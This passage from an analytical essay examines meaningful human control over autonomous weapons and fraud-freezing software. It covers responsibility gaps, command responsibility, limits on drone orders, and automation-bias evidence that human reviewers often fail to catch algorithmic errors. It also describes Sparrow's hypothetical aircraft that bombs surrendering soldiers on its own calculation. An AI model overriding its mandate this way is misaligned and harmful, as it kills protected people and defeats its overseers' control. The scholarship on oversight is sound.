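The American government defends a similar position by preferring the word "judgment" to "control". An operator who can direct every function of a weapon has control, but exercises little judgment if they reflexively approve every strike it recommends. Conversely, a commander who studies a target and chooses a suitable missile has exercised judgment even if nobody can recall the missile after launch.

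This is a good argument against counting approvals, but it weakens the campaigners' case less than it might seem to. Roff and Moyes had already denied that someone who presses "fire" at every prompt has control in any substantive sense. Both sides agree on that, but differ over whether there should be a fixed minimum, such as a human judgment on every attack. The American position is that the right amount of human involvement depends on the case. For example, according to a Lieber Institute article, a system that shoots down drones in a high-threat area may need less human input as it runs than a loitering munition, which circles until it finds a target, would need in a crowded city. In a hypothetical case from the same article, an American naval operator in the Red Sea launches a loitering munition at a suspected hostile vessel. AI identifies and follows the vessel, but the operator must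 use judgment before authorising the engagement, so even this illustration of the flexible standard includes an approval.

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed to allow appropriate human judgment. Whether anyone exercises that judgment depends on training, orders and the law of war, so the reflexive operator could be using a weapon that complies. The Lieber Institute article interprets the wording more broadly, to mean that in practice people must be able to understand, intervene in and override the system when necessary. But the directive also permits weapons that need no operator once somebody has activated them.

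An official called the 2023 text of the directive "a clarification, not a major change", according to the Department of Defense. The revision that President Trump ordered on 5 June 2026 may go further. His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to complete it and requires annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The revision was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) joined the debate over the directive's definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed on 3 September, so the Pentagon may since have replaced the wording discussed here.

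The dispute over the update shows how much this kind of control depends on work done in advance. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would manage the risks if a quick revision compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Cutting tests is dangerous for any weapon, but more so for one that attacks without an operator's approval, because testing provides some of the safeguards that the operator otherwise would.

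Officials also have to decide what to test. CSIS, a Washington research institute, points out that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, while the choice of target is moving into software that directs many drones. A review that examined each drone separately could miss that software. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover it too. It adds that Trump's memorandum requires AI systems themselves to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor their results and correct them. This requirement is closer to a supervisor with a veto than to limits set in advance.

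### A system nobody can stop

Tracking may require too little. Suppose the bank loses access to the controls of version C, and the software keeps freezing exactly the accounts that a careful officer would have frozen. It appears to track the bank's reasons. Tracing seems satisfied too, because the officer who set up the software understood it and accepts the blame. Yet it would be odd to say that the bank controls software it can't switch off.

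Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that their definition requires the system to change its behaviour if the relevant human reasons change. Suppose a court rules on Wednesday that banks may not freeze wages. The locked software would keep freezing them. Its behaviour only happened to match the bank's reasons, without tracking them, much as the image classifier's labels happened to match the facts about wolves.

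This argument works well against software that runs for months. It works less well against a missile that flies for ten minutes, because its users are unlikely to change their minds in that time. But the facts can still change, and if a school bus drives into the target area, the missile fails the tracking condition unless it detects the bus and turns away by itself. A defender of version C can accept this and permit unstoppable systems only for short tasks in places where little is likely to change.

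Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give a different reply. Their third property rules out the locked software directly, but anyone who relies on it gives up the claim that good design is enough without a supervisor. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions, not a complete list, so a system that meets both might still lack something. Anyone who uses their theory to defend version C therefore has to explain why a person able to intervene is not a further necessary condition. Whether that person could act in time is a separate problem.

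Asaro would still object if the software tracked perfectly and the officer could stop it at any moment, because no human would have judged the particular case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that the machine is part of a human's decision-making mechanism, so a human did decide, only earlier and more generally. That may settle who was in control, but it does not give the customer a hearing, and a theory of control will not satisfy someone who thinks the customer is owed one.

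### What designers cannot foresee

Tracing, on the other hand, may be too demanding. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that nobody can predict precisely how software that learns from data will behave over time. The engineers who built the bank's software could not have known that this student's aunt would send money for a funeral on the day the rent was due. If tracing required them to foresee that, hardly any system would meet the condition.

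To be responsible for their software's mistakes, engineers need to understand what kinds of mistakes it makes and how those mistakes affect people, but they don't need to predict each one. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian is responsible even though he didn't know which pedestrian would step into the road, because the danger of driving drunk was plain.

The person with this understanding doesn't have to be a designer either. A pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, but has a duty to check, or have others check, that the aircraft's systems will let the pilot do what is right in an emergency. A pilot who could have checked and didn't can be responsible for a later collision. If the pilot did everything properly and the collision avoidance system was faulty, responsibility may lie with the people who built or maintained the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers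 must make such checks feasible for users. A bank that buys fraud software with no way to learn how it treats students has grounds for complaint against the seller, but also has a reason not to use the software.

The definition is looser than this suggests in one respect. It only requires the person to be "in the position to understand" the system, so an officer who had the manual and never read it might qualify. That is useful for assigning blame, because people shouldn't escape it by staying ignorant, but much less useful for preventing wrongful freezes, because the manual can't help an officer who hasn't read it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing is also meant to ensure that someone is "capable and motivated" to prevent bad outcomes. For that, the officer has to have read the manual. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues are stricter, asking that decision-makers know their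 responsibility at the time.

Saxon's list for generals remains a problem even on the modest reading. A commander may have only a week to learn how a weapon behaves in a city where its makers never tested it. Defenders of design-level control can keep the weapon out of that city, train the commander for longer, or simplify the weapon until somebody can understand it. If they send it without doing any of these, nobody is in control of it by their own standard, even if the mission goes well.

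## Who is responsible when nobody judged the particular action?

When software freezes an innocent customer's account and no officer has looked at the file, the customer may find nobody to blame. The engineers didn't choose this freeze, the officer only set the software's limits that morning, and it makes no sense to punish the software. This responsibility gap seems to favour requiring a human judgment on each decision, because an officer who approved the freeze would have to answer for it.

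### Nobody to blame

The term comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, which argues that learning machines break the usual link between control and responsibility. In outline, Matthias reasons as follows:

1. People are responsible for something only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells operators what to expect, so they answer for the results of normal use, and the manufacturer answers if the machine departs from its specification. People who burn down their house with a candle have themselves to blame, but if the candle explodes, the blame falls on its maker.
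3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own behaviour, so neither maker nor operator can predict everything it will do.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to take the blame fairly.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but the system learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it works. Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be at fault for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but not for this particular wait.

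The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning in use. A bank could stop its software from changing between reviews. Matthias would answer that even then, engineers can't read what a neural network has learned and have to infer it from tests. That makes individual errors hard to predict, but the engineers may still know what kinds of error to expect.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines a more extreme machine. An autonomous aircraft bombs enemy soldiers it has correctly identified as having laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be put on trial when a machine does it.

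Sparrow rules out the programmers. If they warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. A machine that makes its own choices can also make ones its programmers never intended, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander is a better candidate, since commanders already answer for shells that land off target. But a shell doesn't choose where it lands, and the more the aircraft chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the officer who sent it. Sparrow also rules out the machine, because he thinks punishment requires suffering that other people could take seriously, and no foreseeable machine is capable of that. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices but cannot bear full responsibility for them.

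Sparrow concludes that using these weapons would be unethical. He argues that respect for the enemy requires someone to be responsible for each death, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who that person was and why they did it. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody responsible, but he objects to a weapon that typically does.

Sparrow agrees that requiring human approval of every lethal decision would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to abandon the requirement because combat keeps getting faster and enemies can jam the link to the operator. He also doubts that the person who gives approval is always the right one to hold responsible. If an AI system wrongly marks an aircraft as hostile on a pilot's display and the pilot fires, the pilot's decision may not have been the crucial one, even though it came last.

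Matthias dismisses human approval of a machine's decisions in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer where no specialist is available. If every machine could have an expert to check it, he writes, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". That goes too far, because one expert could still serve many more patients if software did the searching.

### Responsibility for a risk

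Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that responsibility requires control but argues that a commander who deploys a killer robot has some control. In his main case, a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs surrendering soldiers because it mistakes them for legitimate targets. Himmelreich says that people control an outcome if they can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if they gave it and would not occur if they didn't. By this test the commander does not control the bombing of these soldiers, since the same order might easily have led the drone to attack someone else or nobody. But the commander does control whether the drone flies at all, and so whether anyone faces the risk of a mistaken attack.

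Himmelreich points out that three tempting claims cannot all be true:

1. The commander does not control this particular bombing.
2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The commander is responsible for this particular bombing.

Philosophers who accept a weaker kind of control, such as guidance control, can reject the first claim. Some philosophers reject the second because they think people can be responsible for outcomes that are a matter of luck. Himmelreich rejects the third and says the commander is responsible for having taken the risk.

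Himmelreich supports this with the example of a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two people at random. The killer has no control over which of them dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. Commanders usually have better intentions, so he adds a second example, in which the leader of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is dangerous. The climber and one ranger die. The leader may have done nothing wrong, but still has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise for it.

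This is a good answer to Matthias, because it shows that someone can be responsible even if nobody controlled the particular action. It answers Sparrow less well, because the relatives would learn why the commander sent the drone but not why it killed these soldiers. The test for control is also easy to pass, since anyone who decides whether to switch on a dangerous machine controls a risk in this sense. How much blame they deserve depends on what they knew or should have known about the risk, and Himmelreich sets that question aside.

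### What a commander should have known

Under the military law doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be criminally liable for crimes that their forces committed without orders. According to *Command Responsibility*, a 2021 article by Miller, a US Army lawyer, liability requires that the commander knew or should have known about the situation and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent, report and punish the violations. Commanders also have to seek out information that is reasonably available, so they can't simply trust a superior's assurances. The doctrine applies at every level up to senior civilian leaders. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also relies on the chain of command to answer Sparrow.

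Miller proposes defining meaningful human control as the control commanders need to carry out these duties. They must understand what a weapon can do, and they must be able to limit at least where and when it operates and to investigate if it does something unexpected. He imagines a weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian vehicles for them slightly more often than a soldier would. A commander could confine it to stretches of road far from any town, use it when there is little traffic, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. On Miller's account, a commander who released it near a town without adequate precautions could be liable for the resulting deaths, even though the commander never chose a target.

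Miller accepts that a commander is not liable when a weapon fails in a way nobody could have foreseen. He compares this to a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray because of a fault, and argues that such a failure is unforeseeable only the first time, because the commander must then have it investigated and act on the findings. But software can fail in many ways, each with its own first time, and one fault could affect a hundred weapons on the same day. Investigators may also be unable to explain what the software did. Miller concludes that lawful use will require AI whose decisions people can review, and that without it commanders may have to restrict these weapons severely or give them up.

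Another legal difficulty is that the doctrine concerns crimes committed by subordinates. A soldier who shoots prisoners commits a crime, but a weapon has no criminal intent, so a court might find that there was no crime for the commander to prevent. Courts would have to extend the doctrine by analogy, or states would have to write a new rule.

### When an institution answers

A victim doesn't always need to find an individual to blame. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that they could travel first and apply for a discount later. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the airline argued the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a tribunal rejected this. The passenger did not have to show which employee or programmer was at fault. Similarly, a bank could compensate a customer for wrongly freezing their account even if every employee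 had acted reasonably.

This works well for compensation but less well for blame. Sparrow wants to know whom to try for a war crime, and a state can pay a victim's family without anyone standing trial. Matthias described insurance and taxes as ways societies share the cost of accidents when no one is at fault. It is also unclear whether a company can itself bear blame. Himmelreich notes that organisations raise responsibility gaps of their own, because they too may be able to make decisions without being morally responsible for them.

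### The moral crumple zone

Requiring someone's approval can also make that person appear responsible for a failure they had little power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of an operator blamed for such a failure a "moral crumple zone". In Elish's account, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the organisations that built and deployed it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

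In version A, the bank can point to the officer's name on every wrongful freeze. But if the software showed only a fraud score, or managers punished officers for working slowly, the officer had no real chance to catch the mistake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people legally responsible without the relevant kind of control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. Li and colleagues argue that whoever signs off on a system's work needs evidence, time and the power to act.

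One of Elish's main examples, however, involves people who were supervising an automated system, not approving its actions. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control and crashed into the Atlantic. Elish argues that blaming the pilots overlooks how automation had given them little practice and then suddenly left them to handle a confusing emergency. The officer in version B could be blamed in the same way, because the bank could say after any wrongful freeze that ten minutes was plenty of time to stop it. The moral crumple zone is therefore a reason to reject any job with more responsibility than power, whether the person in it approves or supervises, and doesn't favor supervisors.

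### Frankfurt's standby intervener

A supervisor who could have stepped in but didn't is a different case. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described someone in a similar position in a 1969 thought experiment about free will. In the version in Di Nucci's *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, Black wants Jones to kill Smith. Black can manipulate Jones's brain, but will do so only if Jones is about to decide against the killing. Jones kills Smith for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt held that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, even though Black would otherwise have forced him to do it.

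Most readers agree that Jones is responsible for the killing. They don't say that Black guided it, although he was ready to intervene the whole time. Frankfurt was discussing human action, so applying his case to people who supervise machines is an extrapolation, but it suggests that being ready to intervene is not enough to count as guiding what happens. If so, an officer in version B who had a veto but took no action on a particular freeze did not guide it. Since the software can't take the blame as Jones can, nobody is then responsible for the freeze in the way that Jones is responsible for the killing.

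Black is still to blame, because he knew that Smith was about to die and, with that much power over Jones, could presumably have prevented it. Letting someone die is a different wrong from killing them, and resembles the failure that command responsibility punishes. A supervisor can likewise be responsible for failing to prevent a harm without having guided the action that caused it. An officer who had time to read a student's file and ignored clear evidence of innocence is at fault. But if the officer was busy with another file because the bank had given one person too many files, the bank is more plausibly at fault.

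Frankfurt's later work supports the opposite view. In 1978 he described a driver coasting downhill who is happy with the car's speed and direction and never touches the controls. He said the car moves under the driver's guidance because the driver is ready and able to intervene. Di Nucci argues that this account of guidance undermines the earlier thought experiment. He adds in a footnote that the account would seem to make Black a participant in the killing, even though Black never intervenes, because he could correct or stop Jones.

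The two cases may differ because a coasting car decides nothing, whereas Jones acts on his own reasons. If so, a supervisor who does not intervene still guides a machine that behaves like the car, but merely fails to restrain one that behaves like Jones. Fraud software falls in between because it has no aims of its own but does select the accounts. The more such a system decides for itself, the harder it is to say that a supervisor who did not intervene guided the result.

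### The act or the limits

People who accept control without individual approvals have to base responsibility on the decision to let a system act within limits. Suppose two banks run the same tests, install the same software to freeze accounts, and set the same limits. At one bank, a tenant loses their home because of a wrongful freeze, while at the other nobody is harmed. On this view, the officers who set the limits at both banks are equally responsible, because they took the same risk. The tenant can demand compensation and an explanation of the limits, but has to accept that no person chose to freeze that account.

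People who require per-decision judgment have to hold that someone is responsible for the particular act, so the tenant is entitled to an answer from whoever decided on that freeze. But an officer who approves a freeze doesn't control whether the customer is really a thief. The officer looks at the evidence and risks freezing an innocent person's account, much as the officer in version C does for a whole day's freezes. Defenders of per-decision judgment need to explain why seeing this customer's file makes the approving officer responsible for the act itself and not just for a smaller, better-informed risk.

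## How many actions may one human judgment cover?

"A human judgment on each decision" has no fixed meaning until somebody specifies what counts as one decision. The officer who approves a single freeze judges one customer's case, while the officer who sets the morning's limits judges a policy. In war, one order might cover a shot, a target, an attack on several targets, or a mission that lasts all night, or it might set a standing rule such as shooting down any missile that approaches the ship.

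Article 36 had asked for meaningful human control over "individual attacks", but people soon began to use the phrase without those last two words. It could then mean control over weapon systems, over their functions of choosing and attacking targets, or over single attacks, as UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*. A general who can ground a fleet of drones controls the weapons, but may have no say in whom each one attacks.

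The legal definition of "attack" helps only a little. The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. This doesn't settle whether a drone that destroys six vehicles in an afternoon has made one attack or six.

### Switching it on

Tim McFarland defended a very broad view in *Autonomous weapons and human control* (2018), a post on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), under the heading "Autonomous control is human control". ICRC policy is a good deal stricter. McFarland starts from the fact that people write the software that controls a weapon. The software's process for deciding when to attack is therefore a human choice, even if no human would decide in the same way. Somebody then activates the weapon, knowing that it may attack, and so makes a human decision to carry out one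 or more attacks. On his account, an army choosing between an autonomous weapon and an ordinary one is choosing between two kinds of human decision, one specified in advance and one made live.

McFarland accepts that the operator may come to make a different kind of decision. The operator might still pick each target, or might make only "broader, more policy-like decisions" and let the software choose the individual targets.

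One reader asked how programmers could still control a machine that had learned new behaviour after they programmed it. McFarland replied that developers would have to restrict what it could learn and check the results, but he left open whether each significant new behaviour would need its own legal review. Another reader asked what was "meaningful" about such indirect control. McFarland answered that one has to judge all the controls together, including the software's instructions and whatever a live operator can do.

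Every attack by an autonomous weapon goes back to a human decision, but so does every explosion in a minefield, since somebody decided to lay the mines. The same is true of a drone released for ten minutes and one released for a year, so a commander can't use this argument to decide which release is too broad. McFarland doesn't claim otherwise. He says armies may use these weapons only where they can show that the weapons will stay within the law, and that some operations may need a lot of direct human involvement. He also suggests that people who want a human involved for the sake of dignity should demand that separately and not call it control, which would be a clearer way to put part of Asaro's case.

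The organisation's own position paper, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), agrees that a human always makes the decision to launch, but demands much more of that decision. It counts a separate attack each time the weapon selects and engages a particular person or object, and treats each attack as starting when the weapon is activated, because the law requires humans to assess attacks and they have no further part in selecting targets once the weapon is running. The drone that destroys six vehicles has therefore made six attacks, all of which began when the commander switched it on. Before switching it on, the commander must make sure that every strike the drone might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active.

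The ICRC lets one judgment cover several attacks, but that judgment gets harder as the area and duration grow. A commander also can't always justify a strike that causes serious civilian harm by pointing to the success of the whole mission. If a country sends loitering munitions against several radars to break an air-defence system, its commanders may weigh the value of destroying each radar in light of that larger attack. If the strikes aren't connected in this way, commanders have to weigh each one separately against the civilian harm it may cause. The ICRC acknowledges that other lawyers and governments define an attack differently.

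### Before the pilot takes off

Merel Ekelhof, who spoke to more than 50 practitioners about how armed forces choose targets, argues in the ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapons* (2018) that in air forces the human judgment often isn't made when the weapon is fired.

In Ekelhof's case study, an F-16 pilot bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander examine and approve the target before take-off. The pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely civilian harm, a recommended number and type of bombs, and the points to aim at. The pilot then flies to where the bombs can reach the compound, but typically won't see it because of the cloud. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs, the pilot presses a switch, and the bombs steer themselves by satellite. The pilot never gathers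 intelligence about the target or analyses whether the attack is lawful.

One could say that this pilot merely obeys a computer, or makes an informed decision by relying on what others have found out. Ekelhof thinks we should instead ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions, because control is spread over many people, and sometimes machines, at different stages.

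States disagree about whether the law lets several people share the legal judgments about an autonomous weapon. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a 2021 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), some hold that a single person, usually a commander, must make these judgments. Others would let everyone in the chain of command who contributes to targeting share them. Critics of sharing fear that it would leave nobody fully responsible. Its defenders reply that armies already work this way, and that it causes no problem as long as the chain makes clear who decides what and people can later trace each decision. Those conditions are demanding, because an intelligence officer may assume that the lawyers have checked for civilians nearby, while the lawyers assume that the intelligence officer has.

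Ekelhof's case shows that the last person to act need not be the one who judged the target. But the staff vetted this particular compound before the aircraft took off, so the case doesn't show that nobody has to judge the target. A drone sent to look for armoured vehicles has no vetted target, however many officers signed its orders. The case also describes what air forces do, which may not be good enough. People can enter or leave a compound after it is vetted, and a pilot above the clouds can't see a bus pull up outside.

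### Six hours over 25 square kilometres

Suppose a commander launches a drone with six missiles and authorises it to strike armoured vehicles for the next six hours in a 5 km by 5 km square containing a main road, two villages and some farmland. No one will approve the individual strikes. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, December 2025), a draft from the government experts who discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, lists four things to restrict in a case like this: the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements.

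The commander starts with the type of target. "Armoured vehicles" includes armoured ambulances and peacekeepers' personnel carriers, so the commander changes the order to tanks. A tank is what lawyers call a military objective by nature, because its military role hardly depends on the circumstances. A civilian bus that an army borrows to move soldiers is a lawful target only while the army uses it, and a drone launched in the morning might hit it in the afternoon with villagers on board. The ICRC objected in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that a restriction to objectives by nature had been dropped from the Geneva draft, and asked governments to put it back. With the new order, the ambulances should be safe if the drone can tell them from tanks. But the commander still doesn't know which tanks the drone will find, or whether one of them will be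 parked beside a clinic.

The commander next shrinks the square to a field, 500 metres on each side, where a reconnaissance aircraft has just photographed ten enemy tanks. The field is otherwise empty and well away from both villages. The square now covers a hundredth of the original area, and for the first time somebody has looked at everything the drone could hit. But the order still runs for six hours. By then the tanks may have left, or their crews may have abandoned them and farm workers may be stripping them for parts.

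So the commander cuts the duration to ten minutes, starting at once. The photograph will probably still be accurate when the missiles land. Cutting the time but not the area would have achieved much less, because in ten minutes the drone could still have attacked a tank in a village that nobody had checked.

The number of engagements matters less than whether the commander knows what the weapon will hit. Suppose the commander had kept the original order, with its 25 square kilometres and six hours, but allowed only one missile. That would satisfy a rule of one approval per shot, but the commander would have no idea what the missile would hit. The final order allows up to six shots, but a person has looked at every tank they could strike. A cap on shots is still useful because it limits the damage if the judgment is wrong. The Convention on Cluster Munitions includes a similar cap. According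 to the ICRC, a weapon escapes the convention's ban only if it contains fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single target object, and has other safeguards.

The order comes close to a human judgment on each decision if the commander has judged every object the drone could hit, along with its surroundings, and can expect the facts behind those judgments to hold until impact. Article 36 accepted something similar in 2013, when it allowed one attack to include several target objects. If all ten tanks are lawful targets in an empty field, it's hard to see what a person would add by choosing which six to destroy, though someone who wanted a human decision on every missile could object that the drone makes that choice.

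If a crew climbed out with their hands up in the eighth minute, a person could recognize the surrender and stop the drone. The ICRC holds that instructions given before an attack are not a sufficient precaution by themselves, because the duty to call off an unlawful attack continues during the attack. On that view, somebody should be able to stop the drone even under the final order.

### A group or a class

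The Geneva experts drew a similar distinction when deciding which weapons to call autonomous. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) recounts that they adopted their report, with an agreed description of lethal autonomous weapon systems, on 4 September 2026. Shortly before, the chair had stated for the record what the experts meant by a "specific group of targets". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, it is a grouping that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. The chair contrasted this with a category or class of targets within which the system selects what to engage. A system can still count as autonomous when people have set only the class.

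"Tanks in this square" is a class, and "the ten tanks in that field" is a group. The difference doesn't depend on size, since a class might turn out to contain a single tank and a group might contain fifty. At the bank, if the officer finds 40 accounts that took money from a known swindler and freezes them together, those accounts are a group. If the officer tells the software to freeze any account that scores above 90 today, the software selects accounts within a class.

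An early version of the British air force's Brimstone missile could only search for targets by itself, inside an area the operator chose. This did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the air force asked for a modified missile that would let a person select the target with a laser.

The chair's distinction concerns which weapons fall under the description, not how much control those weapons need. Governments still dispute other parts of the text. At the same meeting, Turkey said it did not read the references to control as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

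The recorded understanding also has no time limit, though a formation that staff identify at dawn may have split up or mixed with other traffic by noon. And it's doubtful that an officer has "determined" a group by taking five seconds to accept a label from targeting software that drew a line around ten vehicles and called them a formation. The word "themselves" suggests that more than a click is necessary, but it doesn't specify how much more.

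### A strict default with exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to prevent breaches of the law of war, keep somebody accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives. They think the Dutch government's approach, in which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack, is too permissive. A plan is little help with targets that appear after launch, especially where civilians live. They also reject a single strict rule for every weapon, and instead propose rules that vary with the weapon's mission and setting.

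Their rules, which build on Sharkey's five levels, come to this:

1. By default, a person chooses the target, either unaided or from a program's suggestions.
2. A program may select the target, subject to a person's approval before the attack, if planners already knew and mapped the targets. The same applies to targets that turn up in a well-structured setting, provided that a person confirms there are no civilians or civilian objects there.
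3. A program may attack, subject to a person's veto, if it is defending a site or vehicle with people in it. Their examples are the American Phalanx, the Israeli Iron Dome and the German MANTIS, which shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or shells.
4. Anything that makes a weapon less predictable counts in favour of the default. This includes loitering, learned decision-making and operating in swarms.
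5. No weapon may select and attack targets with no human involvement after activation.

The second and third rules are exceptions, and they apply only to cases on which states have agreed internationally.

The commander's original order breaks the fifth rule. Adding a veto wouldn't make it comply, because the drone is hunting, not defending anyone. The final order would be more likely to comply. In later work, the pair accepted that a person who fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks has chosen the targets, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. This is close to the chair's idea of a group.

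The exceptions could leave little for the default to cover, though. If a platoon were in the middle of the commander's square, the drone would be defending a site with people in it, and the third rule would let it hunt over all 25 square kilometres with an operator who merely has a veto. An army at war can describe many of its attacks as protecting somebody. The exceptions also resemble current practice. The ICRC reports that armies typically use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and that an operator who can intervene supervises almost all of these weapons. If states wrote all of that practice into the exceptions, the strict default would constrain few of the weapons they have now.

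Amoroso and Tamburrini have a partial answer, because under their scheme no state can create an exception alone. A use that nobody has negotiated stays under strict control, whereas a treaty that listed forbidden uses would permit any its drafters had overlooked. They later narrowed the third rule to purely defensive systems that attack only objects, which would seem to exclude a drone hunting tanks with crews inside. The limit to objects is harder to evade, since an army can call almost any mission defensive but can't claim that a crewed tank is just an object, like an incoming shell. The remaining difficulty is political, because a country that relies on Iron Dome is unlikely to sign a treaty before it has that exception in writing. States would therefore have to negotiate the exceptions before the default bound anyone.

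## Does approving every action remain a real judgment when there are many?

The officer in version A has to approve or refuse 1,000 freezes a day. At 30 seconds each, that takes 8 hours and 20 minutes without a break. Thirty seconds is enough to read a fraud score and a balance, but finding out that a student's money from abroad is a parent's monthly allowance might take five minutes. At five minutes a case, the bank would need more than ten officers. If it employs only one, the number of cases determines how closely that officer looks at each, even if the bank's rules require careful review.

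### With the answer already on the screen

More time might not be enough, because the officer sees the software's verdict before forming a view. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, and that the researchers had seeded with errors. Participants had the original table and the rules, and spent about 55 seconds on each figure. They caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that they could detect only by understanding the rules. A bank officer might likewise notice a mistyped balance but miss that an odd pattern of payments is innocent.

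Half the participants also had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and this small extra effort led them to reject fewer. They let more wrong figures through but wrongly changed fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bank that requires a written reason for refusing a freeze, but not for approving one, could expect to freeze more innocent customers' accounts. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, perhaps because it was small or because people were already doing their best.

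Experts make these mistakes too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The AI was simulated, so these figures can't be applied directly to a hospital.

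Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, and then saw an AI's estimate. They switched sides to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 assessments. Of those switches, 38 turned a right answer into a wrong one and 29 did the reverse. The harmful switches made up about 7% of all assessments, but that total includes cases where the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher. Time pressure didn't make these switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

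People can also trust a machine too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. An officer who did the same would reject some of the software's correct flags, and thieves could then empty those accounts.

The type of participant may explain some of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job. That is encouraging for the bank, whose officer is also an expert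 doing their own job. But the radiologists saw 50 images and Beck's participants saw ten tables, so neither experiment shows what happens by the 900th case.

### Green's 41 policies

Governments have often assumed that people can oversee a government algorithm's individual decisions. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court cases that call for such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise that a human keeps discretion, and seven demand that the human's part be "meaningful". Green concluded that most research contradicts the assumption behind all three approaches, because people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes.

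Some of his evidence came from experiments he published with a colleague, Chen, in 2019. Algorithmic advice could make people's predictions more accurate, but when people departed from the advice, they were typically wrong to do so. Officials had similar trouble outside the laboratory. Police in London believed a facial recognition system's matches three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Some officials did better, such as child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

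Green's second complaint is that these policies make bad algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the employee who has the final say. That employee becomes another moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the software's failures.

His findings are a problem for people who want a human judgment on each decision, but they don't help the case for version B much. The judges were free to disagree with the algorithm and used that freedom badly. An officer with a veto must also be able to recognise a bad freeze, and must do so without being asked.

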